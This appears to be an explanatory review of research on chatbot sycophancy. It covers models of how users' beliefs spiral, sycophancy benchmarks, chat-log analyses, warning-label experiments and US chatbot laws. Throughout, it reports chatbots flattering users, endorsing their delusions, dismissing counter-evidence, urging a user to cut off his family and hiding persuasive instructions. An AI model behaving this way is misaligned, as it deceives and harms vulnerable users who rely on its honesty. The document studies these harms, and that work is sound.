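A small underestimate does little harm, since the tipping point is already gone at an estimate of 0.4. But a user who believes chatbots flatter people one time in five is nearly as exposed as one who has never heard of sycophancy. These figures assume she never revises her estimate. If she only thinks a low rate is more likely, she will learn from long runs of agreement that the rate is higher.

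A user can also be too suspicious to learn the truth from a chatbot that is honest most of the time. Suppose she is certain that the chatbot's sycophancy rate is 0.8 when it is really 0.2. She almost ignores agreement but gives contradictions their full weight, so she loses confidence in whichever view she voices more often. She is unlikely to become certain of a falsehood, but her confidence in the truth hovers around 63 percent however long she talks.

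The ideal reasoner's result, about 1 percent false certainty, is therefore a reasonable best case for people who know less about chatbots than she does and reason no better. People who have read a vague warning may do much worse.

### What one outside source changes

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from one conversation with a chatbot, while most people can also ask friends, use a search engine or consult a second chatbot.

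Suppose a warned user has voiced her fear of vaccines 20 times, the chatbot has agreed every time, and she is now 60 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous. She then asks her doctor, who says they are safe. The doctor is ten times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Her odds that vaccines are dangerous fall from 1.5 to 0.15, and her confidence falls to 13 percent. An unwarned user who hears the same doctor after the same 20 agreements is still 99.7 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous.

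One benefit of a warning is that it leaves room for outside evidence to change the user's mind. The simulations cannot show this benefit because they contain no outside evidence. A doctor, for example, can supply missing facts that the user cannot recover just by discounting what the chatbot says. She does not remove all risk, since honest sources are sometimes wrong and the 1/99 limit on a warned user's average risk is unchanged.

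Outside sources help unwarned users too, if there are enough of them. Suppose some of the facts a user hears come from honest sources elsewhere, each as informative as an impartial reply. To her, this is the same as talking to a less sycophantic chatbot:

effective sycophancy rate = π × share of her facts that come from the chatbot

If π is 0.5 and only a third of her facts come from the chatbot, the effective rate is one sixth and she has no tipping point. If half of her facts come from the chatbot, the tipping point is 80 percent confidence in the falsehood. If all of them do, it is 60 percent. A user who stops talking to other people therefore becomes easier to mislead, even though the chatbot has not changed.

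Chandra and colleagues mention withdrawal from social circles as a symptom of "AI psychosis" that their model does not cover. By this calculation, withdrawal could also be a cause. Eugene Torres cut off his friends and family on ChatGPT's advice, which left him much closer to the simulated user's position than when he started.

The source has to be independent of what the user already believes. A second chatbot that also validates the user adds little. Gemini helped Allan Brooks only when he asked his question neutrally, so that it had no opinion of his to agree with.

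Outside evidence can also become less persuasive if the user asks the chatbot to interpret it. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots in the harmful conversations they studied sometimes dismissed counter-evidence that users presented. In the model of Ghosh and colleagues, authentic evidence can reverse a false conviction if it is strong enough, but the chatbot retrieves that evidence from the internet and passes it to the user. If the chatbot picks evidence to suit the user, the evidence strengthens the conviction instead.

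### What SycEval measured

Chandra and colleagues take their rough estimate of π, 50 to 70 percent, from *SycEval* (2025). In that study, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, objected to the answers and recorded whether the models changed them.

The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 percent of cases and gave up a right answer in 14.7 percent, so about three quarters of the changes were corrections. A model that corrects itself after an objection may be giving in to the user, or it may have checked its work and found the mistake.

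Changed answers are also a poor guide to π, because a chatbot that agreed with the user from the start could have a high π without ever changing an answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same test but focuses on changes from right to wrong. This better isolates cases where giving in is harmful, but it leaves out every reply that flatters a user who is right.

To measure π directly, researchers would have to raise the same question from both sides. In the model with a fabricating sycophant:

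π = rate of agreement with one view + rate of agreement with the opposite view − 1

An impartial chatbot agrees with the true view 60 percent of the time and the false view 40 percent of the time, so the formula gives zero. At π = 0.5, the rates are 80 and 70 percent, and the formula gives 0.5. The formula works however strong the facts are, and researchers can use it without knowing which view is true.

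Some recent tests come closer to this design. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) first asks a model to comment on an unnamed person's opinions or actions, then presents the same post as the user's own and measures how far the model's judgement shifts.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned in opposite directions on the same decisions. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the person's leaning than when it went against that leaning. If we treat each argument as one reply, this gap corresponds to a π of about 0.3 for a fabricating sycophant and about 0.6 for a truthful sycophant choosing between two facts. The second value is higher because a truthful sycophant often lacks a suitable fact. The conversion is rough because a real reply can contain several arguments on both sides.

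The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not more sycophantic than older ones.

The choice between these estimates makes little difference to the direction of the result for warned users. Rates of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 all fall in the range where simulated warned users did worse with a fabricating sycophant than with an impartial chatbot. The choice matters a great deal for unwarned users, because a rate of 0.15 creates no tipping point.

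### How 2026 models respond in conversations that went wrong

SycEval tested models that companies have since replaced, on questions that have little to do with delusional spirals. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. A newer model wrote a reply to each user message in the excerpts, and another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, most of them linked to promoting delusions.

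The share of scored replies showing sycophantic behaviour ranged from 9.9 percent for Qwen3.5-9B to 37.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at about 21 percent. In the original conversations it was 62.2 percent. Differences in delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, were larger. The original chatbots showed it in 86.2 percent of replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6 percent, but Grok 4.20 without its reasoning mode still showed it in 70 percent.

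The comparison with the original conversations exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers selected excerpts in which harmful behaviour had occurred. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but its sycophancy score was only 35.5 percent when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts. The test also left out the memory and hidden instructions of the chatbots people had used, which may explain part of this drop.

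These percentages are not estimates of π either, because DelusionEval counts behaviours such as telling a user that his ideas have grand significance, without checking whether the model would have praised the opposite idea. It also replays a fixed conversation and never adds the model's new reply to it. The results therefore show that current models still produce the kind of reply that could drive a spiral, but not how often one would follow.

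Unlike real chatbots, the simulated chatbot has the same sycophancy rate throughout. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that personal conflicts tended to draw more sycophantic replies than conflicts at work. It scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest and Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus moderate to high, but we cannot convert its rating scale into a share of replies.

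Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which another model played a vulnerable or conspiratorial user. They used ChatGPT through both its ordinary chat page and its interface for software developers, which most researchers use for testing. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as on the chat page, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. When they tested the developer interface again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

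A warned user who has learned to trust a mostly honest chatbot would be poorly prepared for such a change, because she assumes the rate stays constant.

### Influence between user and chatbot in real chat logs

Mehta and colleagues' analysis of chat logs comes closest to directly checking how the simulated conversation works. They modeled each message that endorsed a delusion as making later endorsements more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The effect can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages.

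This two-way model fit 390,447 messages better than the one-way version, which leaves out the path from chatbot to user. The difference was far too large to be due to chance (likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters).

A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within half a chatbot turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's accumulated influence raised the odds of a user endorsing a delusion in a message by nearly 50 percent. The chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse one again.

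So both halves of the loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated appear in the logs. But their model leaves out the strongest path, which is the chatbot's influence on its own later messages. Mehta and colleagues conclude that public discussion blames sycophancy too much, and that a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier statements does more to sustain delusions.

That tendency could defeat a warned user's main defence. In the simulations, a sycophantic reply from a fabricating chatbot never contradicts her, so she takes every contradiction as honest. Suppose the chatbot has agreed ten times that vaccines are dangerous, leaving her 60 percent confident that they are. She then starts to doubt this and says that vaccines are safe, but the chatbot sticks to its earlier claims and contradicts her. By the model's equations, three such contradictions make her 94 percent confident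 in the falsehood, and six make her 99 percent confident.

This run of replies would be a rare accident with the simulated chatbot, but it could happen whenever she tried to change her mind with a chatbot that sticks to what it has already said. Nobody has shown that this happens to warned users, and the logs record what people wrote, not how confident they were. If it does happen, warnings protect people less than the simulations suggest, especially with highly sycophantic chatbots, where the simulated user is safest.

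DelusionEval offers some support for this worry. Adding 100 earlier messages to the conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the same behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's earlier messages. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

### Which simplifications matter most

Several of the model's simplifications, including its assumed starting belief, affect only how large the risk is. If a warned user begins with 10 percent confidence in the falsehood instead of 50 percent, the limit on her average risk falls from about 1 percent to 0.11 percent.

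Real questions also have more than two possible answers. This makes the user less likely to become certain of any given false answer, but there are more false answers. As long as her assumptions are correct, her total risk of becoming certain of a false answer, averaged over the answers that could be true, is still at most 1/99.

Stronger facts could both help and hurt users. If each fact pointed to the truth nine times out of ten instead of three times out of five, the tipping point for an unwarned user at π = 0.5 would rise from 60 percent to 90. But agreement alone could then raise a warned user's confidence in a false view to 90 percent instead of 60, because an endless run of agreement can count for at most as much as one honest fact, and each honest fact would be stronger.

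How people choose what to say matters more. The simulated user voices each view in proportion to how strongly she believes it, but a real person may always state the view she finds more likely. An unwarned user who did this would have a tipping point of just 50 percent at any sycophancy rate above one sixth. A warned user who did the same would stop testing the view she doubts. At a sycophancy rate of π = 0.5, she could settle at 60 percent confidence in the falsehood and stay there, whereas the simulated user eventually returns to the truth.

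A user's beliefs about the sycophancy rate can completely change the result. Knowing the exact rate removes most of the excess risk, but firmly believing in a rate that is far too low brings back the tipping point.

Other modellers have not settled this point. Ghosh and colleagues object that Chandra and colleagues use heuristic arguments to explain how doubt becomes conviction, and they derive the change from equations instead. But in their model, flattery has almost no effect on an informed user, which stops the feedback loop. They therefore assume that awareness works, which Chandra and colleagues use their model to test.

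## Experiments in which real people were warned

Chandra and colleagues' simulated user discounts a chatbot's agreement because she knows the chatbot may be sycophantic. Real people who are warned do not always do this. In an experiment with 2,610 people, a sycophancy warning lowered their opinion of a sycophantic chatbot but had no clear effect on how much it influenced them. In other experiments, warnings cut a chatbot's influence roughly in half, but those chatbots were trying to change people's minds rather than agreeing with them.

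### Banners above a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited people who had had an ambiguous personal dispute, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each person discussed their dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers told the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it.

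Some participants saw no banner. The others saw one of three, which stayed above the chat throughout:

- The AI disclosure read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy warning told users that the chatbot was AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The longer warning repeated this text and added that such behaviour had harmed people's social relationships and well-being.

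After the chat, participants rated the chatbot and judged whether they had been in the right in the dispute. They also rated their agreement with three statements about making amends, such as "I should apologize for what happened."

The table shows how much each group differed from the group without a banner, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

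| Outcome | AI disclosure | Sycophancy warning | Longer warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
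| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but these effects were small. A difference of 0.18 means that if we picked at random one person who saw the warning and one who saw no banner, the warned person would be the less trusting of the two about 55 percent of the time.

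Neither warning reliably changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection. They cite a similar result by Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

### How much influence the warnings could have removed

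Judging by the confidence intervals, the shorter sycophancy warning could have reduced people's belief that they were right by at most 0.19 standard deviations and increased their willingness to make amends by at most 0.17.

Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about. They would count a banner as ineffective only if its interval excluded an improvement of that size. On willingness to make amends, the AI disclosure and the longer warning met this standard for ineffectiveness, while the shorter warning narrowly missed it. On belief in being right, neither sycophancy warning met it. The experiment therefore shows that the warnings had no large effect on people's judgement of their dispute, but it does not rule out a small one.

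The gap between what users think of the chatbot and how much it influences them is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in being right by 0.08. Only the first change is statistically significant, but the two are too similar to show that the warning affected one more than the other. The evidence for a gap is stronger for making amends, where the longer warning's estimated effect is almost exactly zero.

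Every participant talked to a chatbot instructed to side with them, so the experiment does not show how much sycophantic influence a warning could have removed. For that, Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier work such as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which found that people were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a non-sycophantic one.

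If the chatbot had strengthened people's belief that they were right by 0.3 standard deviations, the shorter warning's estimated effect of 0.08 would undo about a quarter of that influence, and the largest effect consistent with the data would undo almost two thirds. A group with a neutral chatbot would have shown how large the influence actually was. It could also have shown whether a sycophancy warning makes people distrust honest advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing.

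Even so, the simulation would lead us to expect a much larger difference between the groups. A chatbot that takes the user's side in every reply resembles a fabricating sycophant with a sycophancy rate (π) of 1, the setting in which a warning protects the simulated user best. In the model, eight agreements in a row would raise an unwarned user's confidence in her view from 50 to 96 percent, but a warned user's only to 60. We cannot convert the participants' ratings into these percentages, but if people had responded to the chatbot and the warning as strongly as the simulated users do, the groups would have differed by much more than 0.2 standard deviations.

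### Who notices sycophancy without a warning

People may not need a warning about sycophancy if they can recognise it by themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning could do so. Each student used two chatbots to improve faulty machine learning programs. The highly sycophantic chatbot endorsed the student's misconceptions, while the less sycophantic one corrected them. The researchers intended both chatbots to respond alike when a student's message contained no misconception.

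With the highly sycophantic chatbot, students relied on bad advice more often, corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did significantly worse at the task. Yet 17 of them (71 percent) noticed no difference between the chatbots, and as a group they rated both equally helpful and reliable. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because someone who holds a misconception cannot easily tell that a chatbot is wrong to agree with it.

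People seem better at noticing a flattering tone than at noticing that a chatbot has adopted their opinion. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a 2026 study by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Participants grew sceptical when a chatbot adopted their opinion and gave them many compliments. When it adopted their opinion in a neutral tone, they often missed the change and found the chatbot more authentic.

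A chatbot can mislead people without complimenting them, as it does in the simulations. Someone warned that a chatbot may "validate" her could therefore watch for gushing praise, find none, and conclude that the warning does not apply to her conversation.

Some people catch subtler sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how Reddit users tested ChatGPT with work whose quality they already knew, or compared its answers with books, web searches and other chatbots. Some posed as a different person to see whether ChatGPT's answer changed. These are good tests, and posing as someone else resembles asking about both sides of a question, which is how one could measure π. But people who discuss sycophancy online are probably more alert to it than most users, so their posts don't show how common detection is.

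### Warnings that did reduce a chatbot's influence

The strongest evidence in favour of warnings comes from research on political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, and then gave their opinion again.

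Before the chat, some participants read a short warning that language models may have motives other than giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent), or about two points on a 100-point scale.

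In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, the warning had no significant effect on participants' trust in generative AI. This is almost the reverse of Ibrahim and colleagues' result, in which trust fell but the chatbot's influence did not reliably change. However, Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI in general, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about trust in the chatbot people had just used. Orchinik and Rand's participants may have become wary of one persuasive conversation without thinking worse of the technology.

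Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar effect with 1,500 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy, and the researchers presented the chat as campaign outreach. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI disclosure. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same disclosure along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

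The AI disclosure failed even though almost 98 percent of the people who saw it remembered it. A likely reason is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, including those who saw no label, at least 98 percent knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot. This is probably also why the AI disclosure in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had no effect.

People who read the chatbot's instructions reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that recognising an attempt at persuasion made people resist it. But they measured this resistance only after measuring attitudes, so they cannot prove that it caused the smaller change in opinion.

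These experiments show that a few sentences can considerably weaken a chatbot's influence. The full notice in the British experiment reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues' intervals rule out an effect that large on people's belief that they were right, so the difference between the two experiments' results is probably not due to chance alone.

Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, the one in Orchinik and Rand's experiments argued against the participant's original view, except when that view was near the middle of the scale. Participants could therefore dismiss its arguments and keep the opinions they already had. Dismissing a sycophantic chatbot is less appealing because users have to give up support for their own views.

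There is some evidence against this explanation. The British chatbot argued for its assigned policy whatever the participant thought of it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of revealing its instructions depended on participants' initial support for the policy. But a chatbot that argues for an assigned policy to someone who already agrees is different from one that adopts the user's opinion.

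The notices also gave different information. In the persuasion experiments, they described a motive or disclosed the chatbot's actual instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners said only that the chatbot "may" agree with people when they were wrong, although it was instructed to take their side throughout.

### Correcting for an expected bias

People may also adjust for sycophancy without any warning. Conlon and Schwardmann use this to explain why their sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their experiment used 30 decision tasks, including forecasting the stock market, rating support for public policies and choosing how much money to share with another person. Each of the 1,500 participants completed ten tasks. Opposing groups moved closer together in ten of the 30 tasks and further apart in only one, counting results that were at least marginally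 significant. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82 percent of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

They explain this with a model in which users subtract the sycophancy they expect. Suppose an honest adviser would tell everyone to put 50 percent of their savings in shares. Anna is leaning towards 70 percent and Ben towards 30. An ordinary chatbot shifts its advice 10 points towards each user's leaning, so it recommends 60 percent to Anna and 40 percent to Ben. Both expect a shift of this size and subtract it, so each works out that the honest advice is 50 percent, and their views move closer together.

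Now suppose that a more sycophantic chatbot shifts its advice by 30 points, recommending 80 percent to Anna and 20 percent to Ben. They still correct for only 10 points, so Anna thinks the honest advice is 70 percent and Ben thinks it is 30 percent. The chat then confirms what each was already going to do. Only the sycophancy that users do not expect affects their choices.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the experiment found a similar pattern. Most of the convergence disappeared when Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot about twice as sycophantic.

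Another possible explanation is that people had already thought of the arguments for their own side, so the opposing arguments were newer to them and had more effect. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs of this and found none. Convergence was stronger when the chatbot stated more objective facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments, which suggests that people were learning from its advice. The evidence that they were correcting for a bias, consciously or not, is less direct.

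This model is more optimistic than Chandra and colleagues' because it treats sycophancy as a shift in otherwise honest advice. Anyone who knows the size of the shift can subtract it and recover all the original information, just as they could correct a scale that always reads two kilograms too high. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a fabricating sycophant's reply replaces the honest one, so the user cannot recover the honest reply by subtraction.

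Real chatbots can present both sides of an issue or only the user's. About 38 percent of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot supported the opposing side, so participants could still learn something from it. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to consider only the user's side, so participants could find fewer honest points in its advice. This difference may be one reason sycophancy appears more harmful in experiments on personal conflicts.

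Conlon and Schwardmann did not warn anyone in their experiment, so it cannot show whether warnings work. If their model is right, a warning will help only when it tells people that a chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect.

### Why a warning might change opinions but not influence

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's deliberate judgement of a chatbot, while sycophancy works partly through feelings. Their participants felt just as understood, validated and cared for with a warning as without one. The researchers also cite work in which flattery from another person still influenced people who recognised it as insincere.

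The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it. A test would have to change how understood people feel while keeping the chatbot's arguments the same. Other experiments suggest that feelings matter less than content, at least on less personal topics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, the one-sided choice of facts made political attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made people more willing to accept criticism.

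Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that how people feel about a chatbot need not match how much it influences them. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. Participants found the accuracy-focused version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but how often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions.

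With only about 50 people per version, this experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in influence. People who talked to the accurate version were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary one. Nobody in this experiment had seen a warning, so people's opinion of a chatbot can fail to match its influence on them for reasons unrelated to warnings. A fall in trust is therefore not good evidence that a warning has protected anyone.

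People may also accept that chatbots flatter other users but doubt that they are affected themselves. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. It could explain why a general warning lowers users' trust in a chatbot without stopping them from believing its verdict on their own disputes, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought this way.

Orchinik and Rand's second experiment partly tested whether people dismiss a general warning as a problem for others. Some participants read only the general warning, while others also learned which way the chatbot would try to move their own opinion. If people had dismissed the general warning, this more personal information should have helped, but it did not significantly improve on the general warning alone. The comparison was imprecise, though, and being the target of an argument may feel different from being flattered.

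Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning could make users wrongly think they understand how the chatbot works, and so rely on it more. Their own results give this little support. Both sycophancy warnings made people less likely to want to use the chatbot again, and the estimated effects on people's belief that they were right were slightly negative.

The simulations suggest a simpler possibility, that warned people may have discounted the chatbot's agreement, but not enough. The banners didn't say how often the chatbot would side with the user. In Conlon and Schwardmann's terms, someone who expected occasional flattery would have subtracted the ordinary amount of sycophancy from eight supportive replies and been swayed by the rest. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the chatbot will take their side whatever they say.

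Discounting a sycophantic chatbot's replies may also fail to correct for what they leave out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's perspective. A warned user can distrust the chatbot's verdict that she was right but still think only about her own side throughout the conversation, and so may be no more inclined to apologise. This would explain why willingness to make amends hardly changed. The simulated user likewise could not recover facts that her chatbot never reported.

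A chatbot's reasons can also persuade people regardless of where they came from. In the simulation, a reply counts as evidence only because of how the chatbot selected it. But if a chatbot points out that a friend broke an earlier promise, the user can check this against her own memory. She may reasonably find the point convincing even if she knows the chatbot was looking for excuses, but she would be wrong to forget that it was not looking for points on the other side.

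We cannot tell from the existing experiments which of these explanations is correct. Insufficient discounting and the other person's missing perspective seem the most promising, because they need no special assumptions about emotion and fit both the simulations and the experiments. But they are also untested as explanations of why the banners failed.

### How far people and simulated users can be compared

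The simulated warned user is mostly protected from false certainty, while the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment gained little measurable protection. The results are compatible because the simulation assumes that the user discounts the chatbot's responses correctly, while the experiment tests whether people do, and because the two studies measure different things.

Chandra and colleagues count catastrophic spirals, while Ibrahim and colleagues study disputes that may have no clear right answer and compare average ratings on a seven-point scale. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably. If so, the chatbot was right to support them, and a warning should not have changed their minds.

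Rare but serious cases can also have little effect on an average. Each group in the experiment had about 650 people. If one person in a hundred had become dangerously convinced of something, each group would have had six or seven such cases, too few to show whether a warning made them rarer. A warning could therefore prevent some extreme reactions without noticeably changing the average. It could also change the average but fail to help the people most at risk.

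The conversations were also much shorter than the simulated ones. No simulated user could have a catastrophic spiral in eight turns, and a warned user needs time to learn how sycophantic her chatbot is. Real people might also learn this over time, in which case a short experiment would underestimate the benefit of warning them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect of their notice could weaken as people get used to it. This doesn't happen to the simulated user in the model, who applies what she knows about sycophancy as carefully to the hundredth reply as to the first.

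## What this means for disclosure rules and warning labels

California's SB 243 requires AI disclosures, and New York has banned sycophantic replies to minors under S9051B, but neither law requires a sycophancy warning. The closest thing to a demand for such warnings is a letter that 42 attorneys general sent to AI companies in December 2025, which is not law.

### What the laws and the letter require

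California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. As passed, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break. Most of the other duties concern suicide and self-harm, and none concerns sycophancy.

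Notices that a chatbot is an AI tell most users something they already know. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. If the rule requiring a reminder every three hours had covered adults, he would have seen about 100 reminders, but none would have given him a reason to doubt ChatGPT's praise for his mathematics.

In September 2026, California's governor signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists it as amending the section of SB 243 that contains these notice rules. The new law sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Operators must also alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

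New York's S9051B regulates chatbots' replies themselves. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, including any that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". An operator may not provide these features to anyone in the state unless it has checked that the user is not a minor. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service.

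Ibrahim and colleagues cite S9051B as an example of a warning-label proposal, but its text does not require a label. An adult who passes the age check can still use a sycophantic chatbot, and the operator does not have to warn her that it is sycophantic.

New York's law on chatbot behavior with kids doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A transcript may not be enough to tell, since a sycophantic reply can match an impartial one word for word. To prove sycophancy, a regulator would have to ask the chatbot the same questions from both sides and compare the answers.

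The letter from the Attorneys General (2025) went to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Its signatories represent 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They made 16 requests and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Four of the requests would give users or the public information about sycophancy or harmful replies:

- a permanent on-screen warning about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs"
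- prompt notice to users whom the chatbot has exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional replies
- published statistics on complaints about sycophancy
- published safety test results, including tests for sycophancy, before each release.

The on-screen warning would not have to mention sycophancy. A company might argue that a line saying the chatbot can make mistakes is enough, and ChatGPT already had such a line when Brooks used it.

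The attorneys general argue that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and that the chatbot can reinforce delusional thinking. Five of the eight (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the letter.

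### What each kind of notice would tell the simulated user

The table compares four kinds of notice by what a user in Chandra and colleagues' model would learn from each about the sycophancy rate, π. The last column refers to the 2026 experiments on people who had been warned.

| Notice | What she learns | Effect in the model | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Nothing about π | She remains an unwarned user | Yes, with no detectable effect |
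| Sycophancy warning | π may be above zero | She becomes a warned user at best | Yes, with lower trust but no reliable change in influence |
| Published sycophancy rate | Roughly what π is | Most of her excess risk disappears if the figure is right | Not in these experiments |
| Flag on each sycophantic reply | Which replies to ignore | She learns only from impartial replies if the flags are right | Not in these experiments |

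The main weakness of a general warning is that the user has to work out π during the conversation. A published rate would address this, but a single figure for a whole product could mislead her. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations it examined, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality. These are shares of conversations, not values of π, but we can treat them as values of π to illustrate the problem.

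Suppose a user reads that a chatbot's sycophancy rate is 9 percent and firmly believes it. She then discusses a spiritual question with the chatbot, which fabricates information and has a sycophancy rate of 38 percent on that topic. By the model's equations, 14 agreements in a row would make her 99 percent confident in a falsehood, only two more than an unwarned user would need. She would also have a tipping point at about 72 percent confidence in the falsehood, while a user who knew the true rate would have none. Companies would therefore need to publish rates by topic, and users would need to treat them as estimates.

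Complaint statistics would be a poor substitute for a measured rate of sycophancy. People cannot complain about what they don't notice, and most students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did not notice the sycophancy.

Flagging individual replies would help the user more than telling her the rate of sycophancy. Suppose half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic (π = 0.5) and she voices each view in 50 of 100 rounds. If she knows only this rate, she would typically end up about 94 percent confident of the truth. With perfect flags, she could ignore the sycophantic replies and rely on the 50 impartial ones, of which about 30 would support the truth and 20 the falsehood, leaving her about 98 percent confident.

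Imperfect flags could lead users to trust unflagged sycophantic replies. If the flags caught only half of the sycophantic replies, a third of the unflagged replies would still be sycophantic. A user who assumed that every unflagged reply was honest would have a tipping point of 70 percent, compared with 60 percent for an unwarned user without flags. The flags would have to catch at least four in five sycophantic replies to remove the tipping point. A company that could detect sycophantic replies that reliably could rewrite them before users saw them.

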